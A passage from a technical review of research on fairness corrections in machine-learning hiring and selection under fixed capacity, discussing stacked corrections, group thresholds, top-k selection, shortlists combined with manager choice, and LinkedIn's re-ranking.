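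For older Asian men, the uncorrected model had a difference of −0.57 and a ratio of 0.33. The formula gives a favourable prediction rate of 85 per cent for older white men and therefore 28 per cent for older Asian men. A favourable prediction appears to mean that a member is not dissatisfied. The last column shows how far the parity ratio was from 1, averaged over the nine groups.

| Corrections | White men 65+ (approx.) | Asian men 65+ (approx.) | Average distance from 1 |
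|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 28% | 0.26 |
| Data | 85% | 34% | 0.28 |
| Training | 65% | 64% | 0.06 |
| Outputs | 84% | 28% | 0.27 |
| Data and training | 74% | 58% | 0.11 |
| Training and outputs | 69% | 68% | 0.05 |
| Data and outputs | 85% | 34% | 0.26 |
| All three | 73% | 57% | 0.11 |

The training correction accounted for nearly all of the progress towards equal approval rates. Adding the output correction to it improved the average only slightly, while adding the data edit nearly doubled the remaining distance from equality. All three corrections together did worse than the training correction alone. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that corrections at several stages outperform single ones, but their figures for approval rates give that conclusion little support. They do report that training and output corrections together reduced differences in error rates by 32 per cent on average.

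Adding a third correction did not enlarge the pool here, and its effect depended on which two the model already had. Adding an output correction to data and training corrections changed the rates for older white men and older Asian men by no more than about a point. Adding a data correction to training and output corrections raised the rate for older white men from about 69 to 73 per cent and lowered it for older Asian men from 68 to 57.

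Combining all three corrections made predictions worse for some groups. F1 fell from 0.26 to 0.18 for Black men aged 65 and over, while it rose from 0.27 to 0.35 for older Asian men. The researchers call the full combination less consistent than the best pair and warn that it needs careful calibration.

The versions with an output correction were tested on a separate set, a tenth of the records, because the correction had to be fitted on the main test set. Small differences between rows may therefore come from different people being tested. The paper's text also contradicts its table in places. For example, the text gives older Latino men a parity ratio of 0.82 under all three corrections, but the table gives 0.93.

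### Two corrections with the same aim

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, combined a training correction and an output correction that they had derived from the same theory, whereas the combinations described above joined corrections that different researchers had designed for different purposes. Both methods maximize accuracy within a chosen limit on group differences, and neither uses a person's group to make predictions.

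The researchers first trained a model until the difference between groups fell below a set level, then used the output correction to reduce it further. For demographic parity, they tried switching to the output correction at differences of 0.10 and 0.05. They used ACSIncome, a large census data set on income, and records from ENEM, the Brazilian school-leaving exam. Each data set had at least four possible outcomes.

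The combination's balance of accuracy and fairness generally fell between those of its two parts, though it occasionally did slightly better than both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training correction can change what the model learns about people, which an output correction cannot do. A simpler possible reason, based on their theory, is that both methods approach the same best possible trade-off when there is enough data. Once a model has reached it, another correction with the same aim can trade accuracy for fairness but cannot improve both.

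The test covers one pair of methods on two data sets, and it measures accuracy and group differences without reporting how many people received each outcome. It still weakens the general argument for stacking, because two corrections may repair the same fault instead of different ones.

### Earlier corrections and a final threshold

An employer that plans to set a separate threshold for each group needs to know whether correcting the data or the training first still helps. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, studied this with 11,000 models. Their main tests used five prediction tasks from US census surveys, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records, and compared four racial groups. They left out COMPAS and the German credit records, two of the four data sets in the 2022 experiment. COMPAS has serious measurement problems, and the German records are few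 and date from the 1970s.

For each task, the researchers trained 1,000 models, using 20 methods with 50 different settings each. Four methods were ordinary learning algorithms, and the other 16 paired such an algorithm with a data or training correction. The fairness requirement was that error rates be equal, either exactly or within a chosen tolerance.

Corrected and uncorrected models are difficult to compare because the corrected model is usually fairer and the uncorrected one more accurate. Cruz and Hardt solved this by "unprocessing" every model: they kept its scores but reset each group's threshold to the most accurate value, with no fairness requirement. Suppose a corrected model is right 80 per cent of the time with a small gap between groups, and an uncorrected model is right 82 per cent of the time with a large one. If the corrected model reaches only 81 per cent after unprocessing,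 its scores are less informative than the uncorrected model's, and its smaller gap came from its thresholds.

They then took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its group thresholds to meet each level of fairness in turn. On all five tasks, this model matched or beat all the others at every level, within statistical error. Further tests on health care spending data and on two racial groups gave the same result.

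Earlier corrections can still be useful. The most accurate model was uncorrected on two of the five tasks, but on the other three it came from a method that included a correction, so the winning procedure on those tasks stacked two corrections. Cruz and Hardt argue that the earlier correction helped there by producing more accurate scores. They suggest this may be because some corrections use far more computing time. Agarwal's method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary algorithm.

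Given this finding, a developer can test a data or training correction by checking whether it improves the scores. If it does, it can be worth keeping alongside a final threshold adjustment, but if it only narrows the gap, the thresholds could have done that alone. Applying unprocessing to the 2022 experiment would show whether the triples lost F1 because their scores got worse or because their thresholds were in the wrong place.

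Theory supports the result, since group thresholds are close to the best possible way to equalise error rates when a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates of each person's chance of a favourable label. Other researchers have constructed cases where this fails, but Cruz and Hardt found none in their data. They tested only tabular data, and scores from text or video interviews might behave differently. Equalising error rates exactly can require random decisions for some groups, although in one example allowing a gap of five percentage points removed that need.

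The experiment let the number of approvals vary, as the others did. A limit would be easy to add, because Cruz and Hardt find the thresholds by linear programming, and the number of approvals is a linear function of the quantities the program already chooses:

overall approval rate = share qualified × share of qualified approved + share unqualified × share of unqualified approved.

For the invented employer with 1,000 applicants and 35 interviews, the left side would be 3.5 per cent, and 26 per cent of applicants would be qualified. Even a perfect model could approve only 13.5 per cent of the qualified applicants. At that rate, the order of the best few candidates in each group matters far more than it did in any of these experiments.

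## Studies that hold the number selected constant

A few researchers have compared selections of the same size, so any difference in quality comes from choosing different people rather than more or fewer of them. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) did this in *Resource-Constrained Fairness* at every selection rate from 1 to 100 per cent. Sofie Goethals also led the comparison of seven corrections described earlier, in which the number of approvals varied freely.

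### Parity away from the default threshold

Goethals and colleagues first checked whether standard corrections still work when the threshold changes. They applied Feldman's data edit, adversarial debiasing and the meta fair classifier to the Adult Income dataset, then varied each model's threshold to cover the full range of selection rates. The parity difference varied widely, and a small difference at the default threshold did not predict the difference at other selection rates.

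For example, suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and a correction gives both groups a 30 per cent approval rate. The scores follow bell curves, but the standard deviation of the women's scores is four-fifths that of the men's.

| Overall selection rate | Men | Women | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.7% | 63.3% | 0.89 |
| 30% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 0.59 |

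The correction matches the two curves at only one point. If an employer interviewed 5 per cent of applicants, men would have the advantage again and the ratio would be well below four-fifths.

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani directly tested whether a fairness correction still works when the number of people selected is fixed. They used records from Johnson County, Kansas, where a mental health programme had room for 500 people at risk of returning to jail. They trained a model under a constraint on group differences in the share of at-risk people it missed, then selected the 500 people with the highest scores. This list was no more balanced than the top 500 from an unconstrained model, and far less balanced than a list made with separate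 thresholds for each group. The constraint had applied to the model's own yes-or-no decisions, which used a different cutoff from the one that selected the top 500. This is one training method on one data set, but it is the clearest example so far of a fixed capacity undoing a fairness correction.

### Why helping the worst-off group ends in equality

Levelling up, as Mittelstadt and colleagues proposed it, requires spare places. Goethals and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, studied the case where there are none. They proved that raising the worst-off group as far as capacity allows then makes all groups equal, as it did earlier for the selection rates of two groups. Their short proof covers any number of groups and other kinds of harm.

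Let H be the harm to a group, for example the share of its members who are not selected, and assume that H always falls when the group gets more places. The task is to minimize the largest H among the groups without exceeding capacity.

1. The best solution fills every place. If one were empty, the worst-off group could have it, and the largest harm would fall.
2. No group can be better off than the worst-off one. If it were, it could give up a few places and still not become the worst off, and the largest harm would fall again.

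When capacity is fixed, Goethals and colleagues therefore count leaving places empty as levelling down, but not moving them from one group to another.

The proof depends on the assumption that extra places always help. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove a similar result and state more conditions. Capacity must be below half the population, every group must still contain qualified people whom the model could select if there were more places, and the selection rule must be able to treat the groups separately, which rules out a single threshold for everyone.

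The proof also does not establish which harm to equalise. The invented employer has 600 male applicants, of whom 180 are qualified, and 400 female applicants, of whom 80 are qualified, and it can interview 35 people. Suppose the uncorrected ranking picks 27 men and 8 women, and 90 per cent of the men and 80 per cent of the women near the top of the list are qualified.

| What the employer makes equal | Men | Women |
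|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uncorrected ranking) | 27 | 8 |
| Share of each group selected (demographic parity) | 21 | 14 |
| Share of qualified members selected (equal opportunity) | 23 | 12 |
| Qualified people selected per member of the group | 20 | 15 |

Bachmat and Livni Navon use the measure in the last row. It matches equal opportunity only when the groups have the same label base rate. Otherwise, equal opportunity gives more places to the group with the higher base rate, in this case men. All three corrected selections treat the groups equally in some sense, but they differ by up to three interviews out of 35.

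### Finding thresholds that fit the capacity

Goethals and colleagues find the fair selection with a simple search, which they do not present as new:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way and score everyone.
2. Choose a level of harm that every group must stay just under, such as missing 90 per cent of its qualified members.
3. For each group, find the threshold that gives this level, and count how many people it selects.
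4. Add up the groups and compare the total with the capacity.
5. Repeat for other levels of harm, and keep the solution whose total comes closest to the capacity without exceeding it.

The invented employer has 35 interviews to fill. Reaching 10 per cent of the qualified people in each group takes 30 interviews, 20 with men and 10 with women. Reaching 15 per cent takes 45 interviews, 30 with men and 15 with women. The search therefore stops at about 11.7 per cent, where 23 men and 12 women fill the 35 interviews.

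Demographic parity needs no search because the employer takes the same percentage from the top of each group's list. Equal opportunity requires labels showing who is qualified, which an employer does not have for new applicants. The researchers therefore used one set of records to calculate each group's share of the places, then applied those shares to another set. This keeps the total exact, but the percentage of qualified people selected may differ slightly between groups.

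### The cost of a swap

When two selections have the same size, a series of swaps turns one into the other: one person loses a place and another gains it. Goethals and colleagues use this to write the cost of fairness as

cost = p × c,

where p is the number of swaps as a share of all applicants and c is the average cost of one swap. For demographic parity between two groups, p follows from the parity difference in the uncorrected selection:

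p = (first group's share of applicants) × (second group's share) × (parity difference).

The invented employer's ranking selects 4.5 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. The number of swaps is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 × 2.5% = 0.6 per cent of the 1,000 applicants, or six.

In the worst case, every swap replaces a qualified person with an unqualified one. Precision then falls by p divided by the selection rate, and the share of qualified people selected falls by p divided by the label base rate. The paper gives p as the limit on the fall in accuracy, but the limit should be 2p, because each such swap turns two correct decisions into wrong ones.

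| Measure | Largest possible loss from six swaps | Expected loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 17.1 points | 1.7 points |
| Share of qualified people selected | 2.3 points | 0.2 points |
| Accuracy | 1.2 points | 0.1 points |

If 90 per cent of the men removed and 80 per cent of the women added are qualified, as assumed in the last column, the employer would lose an average of 0.6 qualified interviewees. One extra interview would more than make up for this. The worst-case loss is ten times as large, but it would occur only if the model ranked men perfectly and women very badly.

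The number of swaps cannot exceed the number of places, so p is at most the selection rate. This keeps the loss of accuracy small when there are few places, but Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that it does not usefully limit the loss of precision.

The size of the smaller group also limits p. If 5 per cent of applicants are women, at most 5 per cent can take part in swaps as women, so p cannot exceed 5 per cent.

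An employer that can add interviews has a further option, which is to keep the 27 men and raise women's selection rate to theirs. This takes 18 women instead of 8, and so 45 interviews instead of 35. The paper gives a general ceiling on the extra places that demographic parity can require:

extra places, as a share of applicants = g × r / (1 − g),

where g is the disadvantaged group's share of applicants and r is the original selection rate. For this employer the ceiling is 23 interviews. Equal opportunity has no such comfortable limit. With a bad enough model, the employer might have to interview every woman to reach the qualified ones.

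### Losses on six data sets

Goethals and colleagues measured the actual loss of precision on four tabular datasets and two image datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, labelled by whether the person wears earrings, and men are the disadvantaged group. Fitzpatrick17k contains pictures of skin conditions, labelled by whether they show skin cancer. The table gives the average loss over all selection rates from 1 to 100 per cent.

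| Data set | Disadvantaged group's share | Label base-rate gap | Loss, demographic parity | Loss, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 33% | 19.5 points | 2.5 points | 0.9 points |
| COMPAS | 60% | 24.6 points | 2.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Dutch census | 50% | 29.9 points | 2.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Law school | 16% | 19.8 points | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
| CelebA | 39% | 29.8 points | 6.9 points | 0.9 points |
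| Fitzpatrick17k | 32% | 4.0 points | 0.1 points | less than 0.05 points |

Most of these losses are small, but the averages understate the loss for a typical employer because they include selection rates of 80 or 90 per cent, where almost everyone gets a place and there is little to lose. On Adult Income, COMPAS, CelebA and Fitzpatrick17k, the loss was highest at low selection rates, the rates most relevant to hiring. It peaked at medium rates on the Dutch data and at high rates on the law school data, where 89 per cent of people have the favourable label.

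To separate the causes, the researchers changed one feature of Adult Income at a time.

| Change to the data | Effect on the cost |
|---|---|
| Smaller gap in label base rates | Falls, mainly for demographic parity |
| More noise in everyone's data | Falls |
| More noise in the disadvantaged group's data only | Rises, mainly for equal opportunity |
| Smaller disadvantaged group | Falls |

The swap formula accounts for three of these four effects. As explained for random flips, when error rates are equal, the parity difference shrinks if the label base rates are closer together or the model is worse at telling qualified applicants from unqualified ones. Either change reduces the number of swaps. The number of swaps also depends on the product of the two groups' shares of the applicants, which is 0.25 when the groups are equal in size and 0.09 when one group makes up a tenth of the applicants.

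General noise can make the loss under demographic parity small, so a small loss may mean only that the model ranks people poorly. A model that ranked people at random would lose nothing by adopting demographic parity, because its ranking would not be useful to begin with. At the other extreme, the CelebA model is the best of the six at separating positive from negative cases and has the largest loss under demographic parity.

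The test with noise in one group differs from the others because the noise makes the errors unequal across groups. Equal opportunity then requires matching the share of qualified people identified in the group where the model is least accurate. This is a milder version of the collapse that Bachmat and Livni Navon describe. In the other tests, equal opportunity usually needed fewer swaps than demographic parity.

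A large gap in the uncorrected selection can sometimes be closed with little loss of precision. At one of the capacities the researchers examined on Adult Income, the uncorrected selection was very unequal, yet both fairness rules lowered precision only slightly. The gap determines how many people change places under demographic parity, but the loss of precision also depends on how much the people who gain places differ in quality from those who lose them.

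### Fixed lists in public programmes

Rodolfa and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion from four problems in which a budget set the length of the list. They worked with government agencies on three of the problems. For the fourth, they used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for classroom projects, and considered a hypothetical service to help projects at risk of failing.

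| Programme | Places | Label base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | 500 | 12% | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | 500 | 43% | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| Support against dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 | 25% | Pupils over the usual age for their grade, and others |
| Help for school fundraising | 1,000 | 24% | Schools with more and less poverty |

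In every case the uncorrected models reached a larger share of the people in need in one group than in the other. The difference ranged from 50 per cent in Kansas to 250 per cent in El Salvador.

The correction merges the groups' ranked lists. For each person, the researchers calculated what share of the group's cases the programme would reach if it selected everyone on that group's list down to that person. They sorted everyone by this share, from lowest to highest, and cut the combined list at the number of places. Both groups then have the same share of their cases selected, and the order within each group stays the same. The researchers set each group's number of places using data from one period and tested it on a later period, as a real programme would have to do.

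The correction brought the groups much closer together, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes. None of these changes was statistically significant (p-values between 0.47 and 0.84), but the tests used only five to ten periods per programme and could easily miss a modest loss. The small size of the changes is therefore better evidence than the p-values. In Kansas, the researchers also varied the number of places, and precision was almost the same with and without the correction each time.

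A more elaborate correction, which chose the best model separately for each group and then balanced the lists, did worse. Hispanic people made up about 11 per cent of the Kansas records, and with so few cases the method tended to pick a model that had performed well by chance. It then gave Hispanic people too few places because it overestimated how many cases it would find among them. When the researchers resampled the data so that more than a fifth of the people were Hispanic, the method did as well as the simpler one.

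Carnegie Mellon University, where the three researchers worked, announced the study with the comment "You actually can get both." In the paper, the researchers are more cautious and suggest that losses could be larger when a programme has more places, or when the data predict the outcome much less well for one group. The number of places could matter because, when there are few, the cut-off falls near the top of the list. If the ranking is good, many people on both sides of that cut-off are true cases, so a small shift in each group's threshold is enough to even out the shares.

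Goethals and colleagues agree only in part. They found negligible losses at very low selection rates when the label base rate was much higher than the selection rate and the model was good enough. Otherwise, low selection rates could lead to the largest losses. Both conditions seem to hold in El Salvador. The programme had places for about 3 per cent of some 300,000 pupils, while a quarter of pupils dropped out, and pupils selected by the model were about twice as likely to drop out as pupils chosen at random.

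The two studies also differ less than their conclusions suggest. Rodolfa and colleagues tested equal opportunity, equalising the share of cases reached across groups. Goethals and colleagues also found small average losses under that rule, at 1.4 points or less. The larger losses they reported came from demographic parity, which Rodolfa and colleagues did not test.

Hiring may not meet the condition on base rates. The Fortune 500 firm that Li and colleagues studied interviews about 5 per cent of applicants and hires one interviewee in ten. If its screening is better than chance, fewer than 10 per cent of all applicants are qualified by the firm's own standard. The ratio of qualified applicants to interview places is then less than about two to one, compared with eight to one in El Salvador. Such an employer should measure the loss on its own records before assuming that it is negligible.

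### One threshold for everyone

The law may forbid separate thresholds in hiring. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, therefore allow only one threshold for all groups and add a hard cap on the number of people selected. They score each possible threshold by

α × (share of positive cases missed) + β × (share of negative cases selected) + γ × (gap between groups),

where the gap is the difference in the share of positive cases found, and the three weights express the user's priorities. The threshold with the lowest total is the preferred one. If it would select too many people, the system uses the lowest threshold that respects the cap:

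final threshold = the higher of the preferred threshold and the capacity threshold.

The researchers tested the method on income, reoffending (COMPAS) and diabetes data, using three kinds of model and capping the share of people selected at 25 per cent. The cap determined the threshold in 80.8 per cent of 9,000 configurations. With the cap in force, the method found 70.2 per cent of positive cases in the income data, 43.5 per cent in the diabetes data and 40.9 per cent in COMPAS. A random selection of the same size would find 25 per cent.

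The figure of 80.8 per cent depends heavily on the weight given to missed cases and the size of the cap. In a separate test, the cap determined the threshold in only 32 per cent of configurations when that weight was low (α = 0.5), but in all of them when α was 3 or more. It did so in 98.7 per cent of configurations when the system could select a tenth of people, and in 42.1 per cent when it could select four-tenths. Employers usually select less than a tenth of applicants, so in hiring the cap would nearly always determine the threshold.

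When the cap determines how many people are selected, the weight on equity has no effect. The system takes the highest scores until the places run out, as it would with no fairness rule. At the 25 per cent cap, the gap between groups in the share of positive cases found was 25.4 points in the income data and 31.7 points in COMPAS. It was only 0.9 points in the diabetes data, where the groups were people over and under 80, but the method did not cause this small gap.

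The final threshold is never below the capacity threshold, so the equity weight can only raise it above that level, which means selecting fewer people. In one test on COMPAS, raising γ from 0.5 to 3 narrowed the average gap from 19.5 to 16.4 points but reduced the share of positive cases found from 32.5 to 26.2 per cent. With a single threshold, that share can fall only if the threshold rises and places go unused. This is levelling down as Goethals and colleagues use the term. A single threshold cannot move a place from one group to another unless the scores change.

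Singh and colleagues also conclude that standard fairness rules become nearly useless under a tight cap. Their version of demographic parity found 0.6 per cent of positive cases in the diabetes data, but it selected only 0.9 per cent of people when it could have selected 25 per cent. Taking the top quarter of each group would have satisfied demographic parity, filled every place and kept most of the value of the ranking. The comparison therefore shows a weakness in the versions they tested and provides little evidence about demographic parity in general.

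### Changing the score to fit the places

If the employer must use one list for everyone, the remaining option is to change how it scores people. Research on fair top-k selection fixes the number of places, k, and looks for a single scoring formula whose k highest scorers include an acceptable number of people from each protected group. *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* (2025) considers one protected group and suggests setting the limits on its share of the places close to its share of all candidates. Cai (2026), in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, extends the approach to several groups and looks for the formula that differs least from the user's original.

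Cai's example is a college with 500 places that gives school grades and test scores equal weight. The 500 applicants with the highest combined scores include 150 women and 30 Black applicants, but the college wants at least 200 and 50. An admissions officer is willing to move each weight by up to 0.05. The search might find that weights of 0.54 for grades and 0.46 for test scores meet both targets. The college would then apply the new weights to every applicant and still admit 500.

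The search can also fail. If no weights within the permitted range meet both targets, the officer must either accept a larger change, such as weights of 0.6 and 0.4, or give up one of the targets. If one group scores lower on every component, reweighting may not help, however large the change.

Cai offers two ways to measure the departure from the original formula. The first adds up the changes in the weights. The second scores both the original and new selections with the original weights and calculates how much of the total score the new selection loses. In an example with five candidates and two places, the original pair scores 1.45 and the pair chosen under the new weights scores 1.425, a loss of 1.7 per cent. For an employer, the second measure is closer to the loss in quality, provided that the original formula was a good one.

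When candidates have tied scores, the choice among them can decide whether the selection meets the targets. Cai counts a formula as fair if at least one way of breaking the ties meets them. Checking all the ways is quick with a few groups and a short list, but with many overlapping groups it becomes too slow for any known method, even when the formula has only two components. Cai's experiments mainly measure computing speed, using COMPAS and the Indian entrance exam data that Emelianov and colleagues also used. The experiments do not test whether a formula tuned to one year's applicants would meet the targets the next year.

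### Refusals, recruiters and faulty labels

All these methods assume that everyone selected takes the place, but job applicants can decline, so a limit on offers is not the same as a limit on hires. Suppose an employer with 20 posts makes offers to ten men and ten women, and 80 per cent of the men but only 50 per cent of the women accept. It hires eight men and five women and still has seven posts to fill. If it continues down the overall ranking, the next candidates may be mostly men. To hire ten of each, it would have to make about 12 or 13 offers to men and 20 to women.

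The studies also treat the model's list as the final decision, although Rodolfa and colleagues point out that fairness also depends on how people act on the predictions. A four-month field trial of San Jose's housing model in 2017 confirmed that its predictions were accurate, but the fairness results come from analyses of past records, in which no inspector could skip a property or add one. A recruiter who picks 10 names from a balanced list of 35 makes a further selection that none of these studies includes.

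Finally, these studies measure every loss against the labels, as Goethals and colleagues acknowledge. If 90 per cent of the top women in the example with 35 interviews were in fact qualified, but managers had wrongly marked some of them down, the six swaps would not reduce the expected number of qualified interviewees.

Faulty labels can also change who gets the interviews. Suppose the labels record 80 of the 400 women as qualified, but 120 actually were, including 90 per cent of those near the top of the list. With correct labels, equal opportunity would give 21 interviews to men and 14 to women. With the faulty labels it gives 23 and 12, so women lose two interviews because of the prejudice the correction was meant to remove. Demographic parity gives 21 and 14 in both cases because it does not use the labels.

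## Studies of hiring with shortlists and human choice

The people hired from a gender-balanced shortlist can be unbalanced even when the manager choosing them favours neither sex. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) studies this problem with a two-stage model of hiring and records from eight US technology companies. The employer in the model gets more applications from men than from women and wants to hire more women. US law prohibits hiring quotas, so the employer applies its correction to the shortlist.

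### Why an equal shortlist can lead to unequal hires

The model has three steps:

1. An algorithm gives every applicant a screening score, and the hiring manager would give each a second score. Both scores estimate true quality, which the employer can observe only after hiring. Men and women have the same average and the same spread on both scores.
2. The algorithm shortlists equal numbers of men and women, taking the highest scorers of each sex.
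3. The manager hires the people on the shortlist with the highest manager scores, regardless of sex.

Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply, the algorithm shortlists 50 of each, and the manager hires ten people from the shortlist. The algorithm takes the top 7 per cent of male applicants and the top 17 per cent of female applicants. The shortlisted men therefore have screening scores averaging 1.9 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants, and the shortlisted women average 1.5 above it.

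Whether this matters depends on the correlation between the screening score and the manager's score. If they are uncorrelated, the shortlisted women are as likely as the men to impress the manager, but if the manager agrees perfectly with the algorithm, the women who had lower screening scores also get lower scores from the manager.

| Correlation between the two scores | Men hired (average) | Women hired (average) |
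|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.43 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

Without the correction, the manager would hire seven men and three women on average, whatever the correlation. At a correlation of 1, the equal shortlist doesn't change this result, just as enlarging a pool changes nothing if the employer then cuts it by the original score. At a correlation of 0, the manager's choice is random with respect to sex. The manager in this model is unbiased even when a 50–50 shortlist leads to hiring six men and four women, which an observer might mistake for bias.

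How to judge the result also depends on the employer's target. At a correlation of 0.43, the manager hires 1.4 per cent of the women who applied and 0.8 per cent of the men. With the equal shortlist, the manager still hires fewer women than men, but the result goes well past demographic parity (equal hiring rates), which the uncorrected process already satisfied.

The correlation also affects the quality of hires. Parasurama and Ipeirotis show that if two screening algorithms predict job performance equally well, the one that agrees less with the manager generally leads to better hires. It adds information that the manager would have missed.

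### Estimates from eight technology companies

The companies' records cover 799,108 applicants for 3,608 jobs. On average, a job attracted 233 applicants, of whom 36 passed the screening, about seven got past the first interview, and around two received offers. The records show only who passed each step, so the researchers had to estimate the scores behind the decisions. They trained one language model to predict recruiters' screening decisions from résumés and job descriptions, and another to predict managers' decisions after the first interview. Because managers had seen only the applicants who passed the screening, the researchers trained the second model with more weight on those who had been unlikely to pass.

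The correlation between the two predicted scores averaged 0.43. For jobs with fewer female than male applicants, Parasurama and Ipeirotis then simulated a shortlist with equal numbers of men and women, keeping the actual numbers of shortlisted applicants and finalists. Women made up 31 per cent of applicants for these jobs, 50 per cent of the shortlist, and 41 per cent of those who got past the first interview.

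| Type of job | Correlation | Women among applicants | Women after first interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 36% |
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 45% |
| Legal and PR | 0.35 | 35% | 44% |
| Human resources | 0.40 | 41% | 46% |
| All jobs | 0.43 | 31% | 41% |

The differences between types of job seem to depend more on the share of women among applicants than on the correlation, which the researchers consider the main cause. Finance jobs have the highest correlation in the table and legal jobs the lowest, yet both start from the same share of women and end within a percentage point of each other. This comparison is rough because the correlations also cover jobs with a majority of female applicants. However, in a regression across 254 individual jobs, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the predicted share of women after the first interview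 by about four percentage points.

The 41 per cent figure comes from a simulation, and no company tried the equal shortlist. The simulation also assumes that interviews after the first one treat men and women alike. The estimated correlation between the managers' scores and the algorithm's may be too high, because the model of the manager uses only the résumé. Real managers also learn from the interview, and if what they learn has little to do with the résumé, their scores will agree less with the algorithm's. An equal shortlist would then result in more women being hired than in the simulation.

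This study is also a simulated test of résumé screening by a language model, with results before and after a correction. The model, BigBird, learned from these companies' own recruiters. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rate résumés would need a new estimate, because the chatbot's ratings might match the managers' judgments more or less closely than BigBird's do.

### Choosing people the manager would like

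Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose a different way to fill the equal shortlist. The algorithm still selects for high screening scores, but it also predicts the manager's scores and picks men and women whose predicted manager scores are similar. In simulations, this "complementary" shortlist led to more women being hired than any of the other six rules they tried, with little loss of quality.

Similar manager scores could come from adding women the manager will rate highly or from leaving out men the manager would have rated highly. The quality of the hires is therefore an important check, but the companies' records do not include job performance. So the researchers simulated quality scores under various assumptions about how well the algorithm and the manager predict performance.

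Requiring demographic parity on the shortlist lowered the share of women hired. Recruiters at these companies had shortlisted women at a higher rate than men, and the correction removed that advantage. Equalising error rates made little difference, because the screening model's error rates were already similar for men and women.

The simulated managers do not react to the correction. A real manager who knows that the employer has balanced the shortlist may doubt the women on it. Parasurama and Ipeirotis cite research on affirmative action that found this kind of stigma. Managers may also resist an algorithm designed to disagree with them, since many expect an algorithm to reproduce their own judgement.

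### Screening people out and choosing the few best

A model that selects applicants to interview has a different task from one that selects applicants to hire. *Goal Orientation for Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Xu and Zhang, explains the difference with two applicants. Alice's predicted job performance is about 5, with a standard deviation of 1. Bob is riskier because his performance is equally likely to be around 3 or around 6.

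| | Expected performance | Chance of passing an interview with a bar of 4.5 | Expected performance if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5.0 | 69% | 5.5 |
| Bob | 4.5 | 50% | 6.1 |

If the model makes the final choice, it should pick Alice. If a reliable interview follows, it should pick Bob, because the employer can reject him after a bad result and lose only the interview. Xu and Zhang rank applicants by the last column, which makes sense when the employer can hold many interviews. When it can hold only a few, the chance of passing matters as well. If the alternative is to hire someone whose performance is exactly 4.5, interviewing Alice raises expected performance by 0.70 and interviewing Bob raises it by 0.78, so Bob is still the better choice.

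Precision can therefore be a misleading way to judge a shortlist. A list of people like Bob contains fewer qualified candidates than a list of people like Alice, but it can lead to better hires if the interviewers are good at telling strong candidates from weak ones.

The difference also affects fairness corrections. US law bars a model from using an applicant's race or sex, so a model that must select more members of a minority has to guess who belongs to it. Xu and Zhang show that the best model for a final choice then ranks people by

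expected quality + λ × probability of belonging to the minority,

where λ rises as the fairness requirement becomes stricter.

In one of the paper's examples, the two groups are equally large and equally good at the job, but minority applicants score a point lower on a test than equally able majority applicants. Someone who scores 3 has a 68 per cent chance of belonging to the minority, and someone who scores 6 has a 32 per cent chance. With λ at 10, the applicant who scored 3 ranks first, with a total of 11.1 against 8.9. (The paper prints 9.1 instead of 11.1, which gives the same order.) If both applicants belong to the minority, the correction puts the weaker one ahead without helping the group.

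A later interview reduces this problem because the employer can then see who is good and which group each person belongs to. In simulations based on published research about job tests, the average quality of the people selected was 17.7 per cent below the ideal when the model made the final choice and 1.8 per cent below when interviews followed. The ideal in each case was the best result available to an employer that knew everyone's group.

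The paper also compares the two kinds of model for screening, using records of 7,890 entry-level employees at a Fortune 500 company. The employer had to hire 10 per cent of applicants and select minority applicants at a rate at least equal to the majority's. To reach 90 per cent of the best possible quality, it had to interview 27 per cent of applicants with the model designed for final choices and 24 per cent with the one designed for screening. With 1,000 applicants for 100 posts, the screening model would require 30 fewer interviews.

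These interviewers identify the best people without error and ensure that the final selection meets the fairness requirement. Meeting it may require different standards for the two groups, which the law may forbid. The manager in the study by Parasurama and Ipeirotis applies one standard to everyone, so nothing restores the balance after the shortlist.

### LinkedIn's re-ranking

Recruiters who search LinkedIn for candidates get a ranked list and decide how far down to read. A correction that balances the first 100 names may not help if the recruiter stops at 20. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn dealt with this by balancing the list at every length.

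Let p be women's share of the candidates who match the recruiter's search. For every position k, the number of women among the first k names has to satisfy

p × k rounded down ≤ women among the first k ≤ p × k rounded up,

and the same applies to men. If 40 per cent of matching candidates are women, the first 25 names must include exactly ten women, and the first seven must include two or three.

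The algorithm builds the list from the top. At each position, it checks whether either sex is about to fall below its minimum. If so, it takes that sex's highest-scoring remaining candidate. If not, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate whose sex is still below its maximum. Candidates of the same sex therefore stay in order of score.

A recruiter who works down the re-ranked list from the top will contact men and women in nearly the right proportions, wherever the recruiter stops. The method treats all candidates who match the search as qualified, and on that assumption it satisfies equal opportunity. If the search terms exclude more qualified women than qualified men, the re-ranking reproduces that gap.

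LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw re-ranked lists.

| | Original ranking | Re-ranked |
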